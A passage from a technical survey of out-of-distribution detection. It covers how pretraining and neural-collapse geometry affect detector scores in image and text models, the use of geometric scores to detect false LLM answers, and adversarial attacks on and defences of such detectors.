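| Mahalanobis++ | 43.3 → 28.4 | 70.0 → 58.8 | 52.8 → 33.8 |

Pretraining improved every score and changed their ranking. Energy was worse than softmax confidence without pretraining but better with it. Pretraining improved Mahalanobis++ by about 15 points, roughly twice the average gain from scaling the features.

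Part of this may be the legitimate benefit that Dietterich and Guyer found when they added training classes on CIFAR-100. But SSB-hard's 1,000 "new" classes come from ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on the full collection has therefore trained on all of them with labels, and possibly on the test images too, so the classes are new only to its final layer.

If this exposure explained most of the improvement, detection should have improved more on SSB-hard than on NINCO, whose images come largely from other collections. It improved less with all three scores. For Mahalanobis++, FPR95 fell by 11 points on SSB-hard and by 19 on NINCO. This counts against exposure as the main cause but doesn't rule out that it affected the SSB-hard results. Some of NINCO's classes may also occur in ImageNet-21K, and familiar objects in SSB-hard images limit how far its error can fall. Public checkpoints can't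 isolate the effect of exposure. That would require pretraining a network on ImageNet-21K without the SSB-hard classes and comparing it with one pretrained on the full dataset.

Until then, an SSB-hard result from an ImageNet-21K model is weak evidence of how the model handles classes it has never seen in any form. Models pretrained on billions of web images are even harder to judge, because nobody can easily list what the images contain.

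### Cluster tightness in 80 ImageNet classifiers

A study of many networks could show which property of the features matters. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, tested 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with one detector. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps features to a standard Gaussian. It gives every feature a density,

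p(h) = q(f(h)) · |det ∂f/∂h|

where q is the Gaussian density and the determinant accounts for stretching. Low density means an unfamiliar input. The flow uses no class labels, and they trained it for only one pass through the features, because detection got worse with longer training even as the flow fitted ID data better.

Tolerance is the average cosine between features of the same class, and uniformity is higher when features spread over more of the sphere. Across the classifiers, AUROC with textures as the OOD data correlated positively with tolerance (0.72) and negatively with uniformity (−0.68), so networks with tight classes that covered little of the sphere tended to detect textures better. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with tolerance (−0.02) but rose with uniformity (0.50), which suggests that a more accurate classifier may be worse at detecting OOD data.

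The 0.72 should be interpreted cautiously, partly because both measures use features without subtracting the global mean. An offset shared by all classes, as in the shifted version of the running example, would raise tolerance and lower uniformity without making the classes tighter relative to the distances between them. The two correlations may therefore partly measure the same thing. The result also covers only textures, the flow's best case. On a ResNet-50, the flow detected textures with an AUROC of 98.20% but reached only 72.46% on scenes from Places, where softmax confidence reached 80.53%.

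The study supports dividing features by their norm, though it uses a quite different density model. On the ResNet-50, scaling features to unit length raised AUROC on iNaturalist from 49.78%, about chance, to 81.75%. On Swin-T, a small Swin transformer, scaling helped on textures and iNaturalist but slightly hurt detection on two scene datasets.

### Using collapse measures to choose a detector

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether a network's geometry predicts which scores will work on it. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional VGG-13 and a fine-tuned ViT, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 coarse classes, and Tiny ImageNet as training sets. They trained the VGG-13 in three ways, which differ in the loss and in how the network learns to estimate confidence.

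Eight numbers describe the collapse of each network. One is the NC1 ratio. Six measure how close the network is to a simplex, three for the centred class means and three for the weight vectors. In each set, they measure how equal the lengths are, how equal the angles are, and how close the angles are to the widest possible. The last number measures the mismatch between the means and the weights, as in NC3.

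To compare detectors, they rank the scores within each combination of data and training and apply a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, a Conover test compares the scores in pairs. The top group consists of the best-ranked score and those that can't be distinguished from it or from one another. Reporting a group avoids declaring a single winner based on a difference of a tenth of a point. For example, if A ranks best and clearly beats C, but B can't be distinguished from either, the top group is A and B.

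On the VGG-13, energy and maximum logit performed best on near-OOD data, while geometric scores such as Class Typical Matching performed best on more distant OOD data. On the ViT, scores based on residuals or on feature reconstruction error were in the top group at every distance. The VGG-13 was close to self-duality, with a mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13. The ViT's mismatch was 0.85 to 1.27, so a class's weight vector poorly indicated where its features lay.

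A Mantel test then checks whether networks with similar collapse measures also have similar rankings of detectors. It correlates the two sets of pairwise differences between networks, then shuffles the networks to estimate how large a correlation could arise by chance. The correlations were 0.37, 0.62 and 0.63 for the three kinds of VGG-13 and 0.70 for the ViT, all significant. All four remained significant after controlling for performance on ID data, and three did after also controlling for the training dataset.

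The practical test is harder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a model on the VGG-13 networks that takes the eight measures and outputs a shortlist of scores, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They report that this cut the loss relative to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. But the shortlist had about eight of the 22 scores on it, and the evaluation credits it with whichever of the eight turned out best. A random shortlist of the same size is a fairer opponent:

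| OOD data | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The reduction compared with random choice is about 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data. This is still a real effect, but it was found between two convolutional networks trained on small images. The predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs. Collapse measures are related to which detectors work, but they can't yet be used to choose a detector for the kind of model most people would use.

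### What to measure before choosing a score

Some checks need only the network and its training data:

1. Look at the feature vector itself. Count its coordinates against the number of classes, and check whether any are negative. If they are, scores that prune or clip activations need particular suspicion.
2. Plot the feature norms of held-out ID images by class, and compare them with norms drawn from the fitted Gaussians. If the real norms vary much more, use Mahalanobis distance only on scaled features.
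3. Run black images, single colours and noise through the network. A score that accepts them has a fault that costs nothing to find. Passing is weak evidence, because photographs of new classes may have long features where blank images have short ones.
4. Measure the angle between each weight vector and its centred class mean. NCI assumes that they nearly coincide. If they don't, a score that uses the class means or a principal subspace is a safer candidate.

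These checks can rule scores out. To choose among the rest, a user should compare at least softmax confidence, energy, ViM and Mahalanobis++ at the intended threshold, using real images of the kind the system might meet, including near-OOD ones. The classes in these images should also be missing from the pretraining data, as far as its contents can be established. The comparison has to be repeated after any fine-tuning, since changing the learning rate and augmentation doubled the error of Mahalanobis distance on the ViT-B/16.

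## Text classifiers and language models

Last-layer geometry applies differently to text classifiers and language models. Fine-tuning a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, on a few labels, such as the requests a banking assistant can handle, gives it class means like those of an image classifier, so the same out-of-distribution scores apply. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and several conditions for neural collapse fail.

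Text classifiers and language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text that may include almost any topic, so studies define "in-distribution" by the task's dataset. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state this explicitly in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*

### Why a vocabulary can't form a simplex

Suppose a language model has 50,000 tokens and 4,096 feature dimensions. A full simplex would need 49,999 dimensions. To see how close the model can get, scale the N centred class means to unit length and put their inner products in an N × N matrix. Its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most p of them are nonzero, where p is the number of feature dimensions. The sum of their squares is therefore at least N²/p. That sum also equals N plus the squared cosines of all ordered pairs of different means, so

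average squared cosine ≥ (N/p − 1)/(N − 1)

For 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.00022, which corresponds to a typical cosine with a magnitude of about 0.015. In a simplex, every cosine would be −0.00002. Both cosines correspond to angles within a degree of 90°, so the means can still be almost perpendicular.

The effect on residual scores is larger. The class means can span the whole feature space, as in a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, so there is no residual unless the detector uses a smaller principal subspace.

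The training data cause further problems. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) studied models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The number of examples per token varied widely, with a mean of about 16,000 and a standard deviation of over 32,000. Over half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those had a comma next.

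Identical contexts have identical features. If different tokens follow the same context, its feature belongs to several classes and cannot lie at the mean of each one, so NC1 fails. The best possible prediction after "Once upon a time" gives the comma a probability of about 75%, so softmax confidence is limited on one of the most familiar contexts in the data. Language model training also usually makes only a few passes through the data and stops long before the terminal phase.

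### The weaker structure in language models

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters and feature widths from 64 to 1,024, and looked for each collapse property:

- **Variability (NC1).** Scatter within token classes fell relative to the distances between class means as models grew and trained longer.
- **Even spacing (NC2).** The average cosine between centred means fell to about 0.001, but cosines varied more between pairs in larger models. A looser property, hyperspherical uniformity, developed more consistently. It requires only that the directions of the means spread evenly over a sphere.
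- **Self-duality (NC3).** The weight vectors did not align with their class means as models grew. The degree of misalignment did become more similar across tokens.
- **Nearest mean (NC4).** The model's prediction matched the token with the nearest class mean far more often than chance, and more often in larger models.

The first result needs some caution because its measure of scatter depends on feature length. For each pair of classes, the measure is the average variance divided twice by the squared distance between the class means. Doubling the length of every feature leaves the geometry unchanged but reduces this measure to a quarter. Class means did get longer with width and training, so part of the apparent collapse may only reflect longer features.

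To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, the researchers trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Hyperspherical uniformity and agreement with the nearest mean each explained about 49% of the variation in validation loss, and the scatter measure explained 19%. The study tested prediction on ordinary text, not OOD detection, so it doesn't show whether a more collapsed language model is better at recognising unfamiliar text.

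### Fine-tuned encoders and unsupported requests

The geometry of fine-tuned encoders is much closer to that of image classifiers. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, to recognise intents, the actions that users ask a dialogue system to perform. They used three datasets:

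- **CLINC150** has 150 intents and 1,000 OOD test requests for actions that none of these intents covers.
- **ROSTD** has 12 intents. Its OOD requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional.
- **SNIPS** has seven intents. They withheld some at random to serve as OOD data and averaged over the splits.

The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
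|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.1 / 12.5 | 99.3 / 1.8 | 95.3 / 18.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 / 7.3 | 99.8 / 1.0 | 97.6 / 11.2 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on all three, but its SNIPS result varied greatly between splits, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points in FPR95. Its performance also depended on the encoder. With a convolutional network on SNIPS, its AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for softmax confidence.

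For CLINC150, RoBERTa's class means had an average pairwise cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and their lengths varied by about 1%. This is close to a simplex, whose pairwise cosines would be −0.007 for 150 classes. RoBERTa's features had an average cosine of 0.96 with their own class mean. The convolutional network's class means had an average pairwise cosine of 0.35.

Podolskiy and colleagues also split the Mahalanobis distance into principal components. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, components beyond the 150th contributed much of the distance for OOD requests but little for ID requests. Here, Mahalanobis distance therefore seems to use the same information as a residual score. A version that measured distance from a single overall mean, without class labels, did about as well and needed less training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*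 (2021) also uses Mahalanobis distances without class labels.

Many of the remaining errors were on near-OOD requests. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because CLINC150 has an intent for sending texts. Other errors came from the labels. CLINC150 labels a request for today's weather forecast as OOD, even though the dataset has a weather intent.

### When fine-tuning helps and when it hurts

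Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning was crucial, while Uppaal and colleagues found that an encoder without fine-tuning could detect OOD text almost perfectly. Much of the difference comes from the choice of OOD inputs. Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa on text from other datasets and on withheld classes from the same dataset, for which they divided the sections of a news site into ID and OOD classes. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the pretrained network and then after ten passes of fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

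| ID data → OOD data | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 0.0 → 28.5 | 0.0 → 41.0 |
| Newsgroup posts → long film reviews (IMDB) | 1.2 → 20.6 | 1.9 → 29.2 |
| Long film reviews → short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.4 → 61.8 | 21.0 → 74.1 |
| News sections → withheld news sections | 93.9 → 46.7 | 84.5 → 46.5 |

Fine-tuning made it harder to detect text from other datasets but easier to detect withheld classes. The near-perfect results may partly reflect differences in length and style, since newsgroup posts look unlike single sentences. The film-review test covers only such differences, because both datasets have the same labels.

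In the pretrained network, the means of the newsgroup classes were 1.5 degrees apart, while features lay 4.3 degrees from their own class mean on average. The posts formed one tight cluster, which makes text from elsewhere easy to detect but leaves the classes mixed together. Fine-tuning splits that cluster by class and separates withheld classes better, but Uppaal and colleagues observed that texts from other datasets then fell between the class clusters.

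Their record of the fine-tuning also bears on whether tighter collapse improves detection. These are the values for newsgroup posts against RTE:

| Measure | After 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Angle between class means (degrees) | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Angle from feature to own class mean (degrees) | 24.3 | 14.3 |
| AUROC, softmax confidence (%) | 75.7 | 83.3 |
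| AUROC, KNN (%) | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | 96.1 | 94.5 |

The classes tightened and the angles between their means approached 93 degrees, as in a 20-class simplex, yet both distance scores got slightly worse. Softmax confidence improved but still performed much worse than either. The average angular gap between ID and OOD features widened from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees, so the decline must come from a change that this average doesn't show. One possibility is that a growing minority of OOD texts land close to a class mean.

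Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between accuracy and detection. Training only a new final layer keeps the pretrained features intact but reached only about 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

### Reducing a sentence to one vector

An image classifier produces one feature vector per image, whereas a transformer produces one for every token. A detector has to choose or combine them:

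- **First token.** Encoders such as RoBERTa place a special token at the start of the text. Every position can draw on the whole text, so its vector can represent the sentence.
- **Average.** The detector averages the vectors of all tokens.
- **Last token.** In a language model, each position draws only on the text before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole sentence.

Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between using the first token and using the average for the pretrained RoBERTa. But nearly all the results were perfect, so the test couldn't have shown much of a difference.

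The choice of layer mattered more. RoBERTa's classification head has a dense layer followed by the final linear layer, and the results above use the vector before the dense layer. Using the vector after it, which the final layer receives, raised the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 28.5% to 37.3% on RTE, but only from 46.7% to 49.0% on withheld news sections. Neural collapse describes the vector after the dense layer, so the features that worked better here come from one layer earlier than those the theory describes.

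### Features crowded into a few directions

A language model's features can all point in nearly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. A large offset shared by all features has this effect, as in the shifted version of the running example, where angles measured from the origin barely separated the classes.

A fourth coordinate of 100 in every feature would also make the norm less informative, because the lengths of A and E would differ by only 0.4 instead of 8.1. If that coordinate varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 5, the variation would be much larger than this difference. Subtracting the global mean removes a constant offset but not the variation, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for both.

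Crowded class means need not prevent detection. KNN compares only directions, and it detected text from most other datasets almost perfectly in the pretrained RoBERTa, where the class means were 1.5 degrees apart. Detection depends on whether OOD texts lie outside the narrow range of directions that ID texts occupy.

### Large language models on new topics and new intents

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, an early family of openly available large language models. They used the last token's vector to detect text from new datasets and, in a second test, new intents within one topic. For the second test, they took requests about banking or travel and treated half of the intents as OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent without fine-tuning.

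| ID data | Parameters | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, OOD from other datasets | 7 billion | 99.7 | 99.8 | 44.1 | 57.1 |
| Newsgroup posts, OOD from other datasets | 65 billion | 100 | 99.9 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Banking intents, OOD from banking | 7 billion | 89.6 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| Banking intents, OOD from banking | 65 billion | 95.1 | 95.6 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
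| Travel intents, OOD from travel | 7 billion | 89.5 | 88.7 | 58.4 | 63.7 |
| Travel intents, OOD from travel | 65 billion | 95.9 | 97.6 | 73.9 | 75.5 |

Every model detected inputs from new datasets almost perfectly. New intents were harder to detect, and the largest model did clearly better on them. With the cosine score, its FPR95 was 20.0% on banking and 7.6% on travel, compared with 58.7% and 73.8% for the smallest model.

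The logit scores were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they used only the logit for the first token of each class name, and without fine-tuning the model had not learned to answer with those names. Their poor results therefore don't show that logits are uninformative in a language model trained for the task.

The paper presents the cosine score as the best detector, but without fine-tuning it performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage is clearest when labelled data are scarce. In a fine-tuning test with one example per class, cosine reached an AUROC of 95.4%, while Mahalanobis distance reached exactly 50%. With a single example, each class mean is the example itself, so the within-class covariance is zero and contains no information about the usual spread. *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, concludes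 that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage in transformers but no absolute lead.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute cosine's success to isotropy, meaning that LLaMA's features spread evenly in all directions. If the covariance were proportional to the identity matrix, Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features would rank inputs exactly as cosine does. But two scores can also agree because the task is easy. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes criticism of earlier isotropy measures and finds that making features less isotropic tends to improve performance on language tasks. So isotropy may not be well established or generally desirable.

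### False answers as a detection problem

A more recent use of these scores is to detect false answers, often called hallucinations. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat this as a hypothesis test and draw a parallel with OOD detection. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply the geometric scores directly. Their method has three steps:

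1. At each step of the answer, take the feature vector h from which the model predicts the next token.
2. Compute a geometric score for the token with the largest logit.
3. Average the scores over the answer and flag it if the average is low.

One of their scores is NCI without its norm term. NCI needs the global mean of the training features, which is impractical to compute for a language model. They replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. Llama's final layer has no biases, so this point is the origin, and the score becomes

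w_c · h / ‖h‖

where c is the token with the largest logit. This is just the maximum logit divided by the feature norm. Llama also normalises each feature just before the final layer, so the division may change the ranking only slightly. Their comparison doesn't include the maximum logit, which makes it hard to tell how much the geometry adds.

On a set of commonsense questions, NCI had a lower AUROC with the average feature of the training questions (62.79%) than with the origin (66.07%). Uneven token frequencies may be one reason. If 90% of the features in the running example belonged to class 1 and 5% to each of the others, the average feature would be (8.5, 0, 0). Measured from that average, A's cosine with μ_1 would fall from 0.99 to 0.33, even though A is a familiar feature.

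The second score, fDBD, measures how far a feature would have to move before another token overtook the most likely one. For an alternative token j, the distance is approximately

(z_c − z_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖

The fDBD score averages the distance from h to the decision boundaries of the alternative classes, then divides by the distance from h to the global mean. Under an exact simplex with equal biases and a global mean of zero, it would rank inputs the same way as the cosine, because the denominators in the boundary distances would all be equal and the gaps between the logits would add up to C times the largest centred logit. Any difference between the fDBD and cosine rankings therefore comes from a departure from these conditions.

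The table gives AUROC in per cent for separating correct from incorrect answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, averaged over tokens.

| Model | Score | Commonsense (CSQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| | NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| | fDBD | 68.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
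| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| | NCI | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| | fDBD | 71.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Perplexity | 58.4 | 76.9 | 53.9 |
| | NCI | 64.5 | 75.8 | 60.3 |
| | fDBD | 65.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |

The geometric scores beat perplexity in all but one case, but they are far too unreliable to use alone. Some of their margins over other simple scores were also tiny. For example, softmax confidence reached 66.0% on the commonsense questions with Llama, practically the same as NCI. The algebra test has only 254 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of about three points, although the scores share part of that error because they are computed on the same answers.

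fDBD does not need to compare the predicted token with the whole vocabulary. On the commonsense questions with Llama, using only the distance to the decision boundary with the most likely alternative gave an AUROC of 68.6%, compared with 68.2% for all alternatives and 69.2% for the top thousand. Most of the useful information seems to come from the margin between the two most likely tokens.

A false answer isn't OOD in the same sense as a photograph of a new class, because the correct tokens are always in the vocabulary and the question may be familiar. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues argue that detecting either one is a matter of measuring the model's uncertainty. If so, the scores should miss errors the model makes confidently. Their tests included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on which NCI reached 68.2% and perplexity 63.8%.

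Averaging scores over the answer can also hide a local mistake. If nine steps score 0.9 and a tenth, with a wrong digit, scores 0.1, the average is 0.82. A correct answer that scores 0.8 at every step would be rated worse. Separately, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report that the advantage of their scores can shrink on trivia questions whose answers are a few tokens long.

They tested only two geometric scores and left the rest to future work. None of these studies tests NECO, ViM or the feature norm on a language model, or NCI on a fine-tuned text encoder. Results from vision transformers are a poor substitute for these tests, since the same scores vary so much from one vision transformer to another. All the detectors also need the model's internal features, which companies generally don't provide when they offer a model only through an online interface.

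## Inputs deliberately altered to look familiar

An attacker can search for a small alteration to an OOD input that makes the detector accept it. The OOD inputs in earlier sections were not designed to evade detection. Last-layer scores are vulnerable to such attacks because each one summarises the feature vector in a single number, and the attacker only has to change that number.

### How far a feature has to move

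Suppose the attacker starts from B, the far-OOD feature at (1, 1, 3), and wants the detector to accept it. Suppose also that each detector's threshold is set so that it just accepts C, the near-OOD feature at (7, 2, 1). The table gives the shortest movement that makes each detector accept B.

| Score | B | Threshold | Shortest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual length | 3.0 | at most 1.0 | 2.0 |
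| Cosine with nearest mean | 0.30 | at least 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Feature norm | 3.3 | at least 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Distance to nearest mean | 9.5 | at most 3.7 | 5.8 |

Moving B all the way to C requires a shift of length √(6² + 1² + 2²) = √41, or about 6.4, and satisfies all four thresholds. Combining the scores would therefore make the attack harder than attacking the residual alone, but only slightly harder than attacking distance alone.

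The attacker can change the feature only by changing the input. Under the limited-sensitivity condition from the section on collapse, features move at most K times as far as the input. Moving B to C therefore requires an input change of at least 6.4/K.

### Why the bound guarantees little

Robustness tests usually limit how much each colour value may change. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The bound rules out moving B to C within that limit only if K is below about 3.7.

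At K = 100, the bound guarantees only that the input changes by at least 0.064. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 0.3 of a brightness step per value. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid K for the whole network, but the product grows quickly. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 give a K of about 3,300.

A large K doesn't prove that an attack exists, since the true sensitivity near a particular image may be much lower. But a score that hardly changes under random noise can change a lot under a chosen alteration of the same size, because many small changes can add up. For example, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values and every weight has magnitude 0.1. Changes of 8/255 with random signs typically shift the score by about 0.17. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the shift is 9.6.

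Scaling features to unit length increases sensitivity when the feature is short. A sideways movement of 0.5 turns a feature of length 9 by about 3 degrees and a feature of length 1 by about 27.

### Do tight clusters leave more room for error?

Tight clusters allow a stricter threshold. If the accepted distance from a class mean shrinks from 3.7 to almost zero, the distance B must move to be accepted rises from 5.8 to 9.5. A stricter threshold can't increase it further unless B or the class means change position.

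Tight clusters can also increase K. If an image of class 1 and an image of class 2 are 10 apart, and their features lie at μ_1 and μ_2, which are 17.3 apart, then K is at least 1.73. If the features stay at μ_1 for the first 4.5 units of the path between the images and at μ_2 for the last 4.5, they must change by 17.3 within one unit of input, so K is at least 17.3. An OOD image near such a steep stretch would be easy to push towards a class mean.

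Tight clusters for all images similar to the training images would force the network to have these plateaus, but collapse on the training images alone does not. The loss from higher sensitivity has no limit, so it can outweigh the limited gain from a stricter threshold. NC1 therefore can't be used to tell whether a network leaves more or less room for error.

### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker chooses the perturbation with knowledge of the detector. Many published tests instead use perturbations designed only to cause misclassification, then check whether the detector flags the result. These tests overstate the detector's robustness because the perturbations are not designed to keep its score normal.

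In the running example, such an attack might push a feature from class 1 to (−15, 26, 0), three times as far from the origin as μ_2. The classifier then predicts the wrong class with near-total confidence, but the feature is at a distance of 20 from the nearest mean, so a distance score flags it easily. An attacker who knew about the detector would push the feature only as far as μ_2, where the distance score would not flag it.

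Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of non-adaptive test on 16 detectors in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They altered ID images to fool a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table shows how well six scores separated altered from unaltered images under a strong multi-step attack (AUROC in per cent).

| Score | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
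|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 99.95 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 95.2 |
| KNN | 69.2 | 55.7 |
| ViM | 56.8 | 5.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Energy | 39.6 | 0.1 |

On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 49.2%, about chance, against an attack that seeks the smallest change that flips the label. Its near-perfect results against other attacks may therefore be due largely to those attacks changing the input more than necessary.

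*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a detector's success against attacks that ignore it as weak evidence. The paper's own score, which measures how stable a prediction is under a set of small changes to the image, shows why. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its AUROC was 0.73 against an ordinary attack but 0.05 against an adaptive attack, which took the score into account. The adaptive attack also fooled the classifier less often, so adaptive results should be reported with the attack's success rate.

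Mahalanobis distance has failed in the same way. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could rarely recognise them, while a ResNet-18 kept its original label. With a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images, Mahalanobis distance flagged every altered image when the attack ignored the detector. It flagged none when the attack was also designed to evade it, and the network still kept its label at least 99% of the time. A second detector fitted on separate data failed too, so the attacker needed to know only what kind of detector was in use. The alterations had a Euclidean length of about 12, roughly seven times the maximum under a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, so the experiment doesn't show that small changes are enough to evade detection.

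### When small changes target the score

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) made small changes to images, limited to 8/255, so that ID images would look unfamiliar and OOD images would look familiar. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 88.5% to 4.3%. With house numbers as the OOD set, it fell from 99.1% to 0.6%, which means almost every OOD image scored as more familiar than almost every ID image.

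The 4.3% and the 84.5% that Lorenz and colleagues measured both concern CIFAR-10 classifiers and the same perturbation limit. The first is for separating OOD from ID images and the second is for separating altered from unaltered ID images, so the second is not evidence of protection against attacks that alter OOD images to look familiar.

Altering both groups makes the test harsher, but altering only the OOD images also makes detection much worse. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested this in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, using a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and averaging over six OOD sets. The AUROC of fDBD, a feature-based score that uses distances to decision boundaries, was 69.5% at 2/255, 43.5% at 4/255 and 17.9% at 8/255. Energy's AUROC was only 3.2% at 8/255, so fDBD degraded more slowly but still failed.

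Relative Mahalanobis distance may be more robust. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) cites earlier work in which softmax confidence and ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed drastically under perturbation, while the relative version remained useful. Confirming this would require an adaptive test at the limits used above.

These evaluations omit most collapse-based scores, including NCI, NECO, NuSA, MahaVar, CIDER, PALM, EPA and the plain feature norm, and they test ViM and KNN only with non-adaptive attacks. The EPA paper's title calls the method robust, but its experiments included no deliberate attacks. In the example, the residual needed the smallest movement, which gives some reason to expect residual scores to be fragile, but real networks may stretch some directions much more than others.

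### Adversarial training with and without outliers

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data, so the network learns to give them the same output as the originals. Several methods also train on altered outliers. ALOE takes outliers from an auxiliary dataset, ATOM selects the most informative ones, and ATD and RODEO generate them.

Mirzaei and Mathis compared these methods with their own, AROS. The figures are AUROC percentages for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The last column comes from a stronger attack that adapts to the model.

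| Method | Unaltered | Altered | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | 88.5 | 4.3 | – |
| Adversarial training on ID data, Mahalanobis | 81.4 | 25.6 | – |
| ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| ATOM | 94.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| RODEO | 75.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 76.4 |

Adversarial training on ID data lowered the score of Mahalanobis distance by seven points on unaltered images, and its score on altered images was still well below chance. Training with outliers did not reliably help on this near-OOD test. RODEO did much better on LSUN scenes, scoring 99.0% before the attack and 85.1% after it, so its protection depends heavily on the kind of OOD input.

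The original tests of the earlier methods were easier. According to Mirzaei and Mathis, ALOE's evaluation limited alterations to 1/255, and ATOM's altered only the OOD images.

### Stabilised embeddings

AROS tries to undo the movement of the feature before computing a score. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on ID images and fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. Draw unlikely features from these Gaussians to serve as artificial outliers.
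2. Pass every feature through a dynamical system, dz/dt = f(z), which starts at the feature and runs for a fixed time. Train f so that ID features and artificial outliers settle at separate stable points.
3. Classify the result as ID or OOD with a final layer whose weight vectors are orthogonal, which keeps the two groups apart.

Near a stable point z*, the system pulls a displaced feature back. With dz/dt = −(z − z*), a displacement of 1 shrinks to e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, after a time of 5, the running time that Mirzaei and Mathis use. But stability is local, so if the perturbation pushes a feature into the region that flows to the other stable point, the system moves it to that point instead, as the attacker intended. The training loss only encourages stability at the training features, so the theory doesn't guarantee a result for new images.

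The stability loss accounts for most of the measured gain. Replacing it with an ordinary classification loss lowered AUROC on altered images from 80.1% to 17.6%. Removing adversarial training from the first step lowered AUROC to 56.7%.

On unaltered images, AROS does worse than methods without a defence, by an amount that varies with the dataset. It nearly matched Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network for CIFAR-100 images, but scored 93.0% on house numbers, where Mahalanobis distance scored 99.1%. Its average over 15 combinations of datasets was 82.0%, compared with 93.4% for the best method without a defence.

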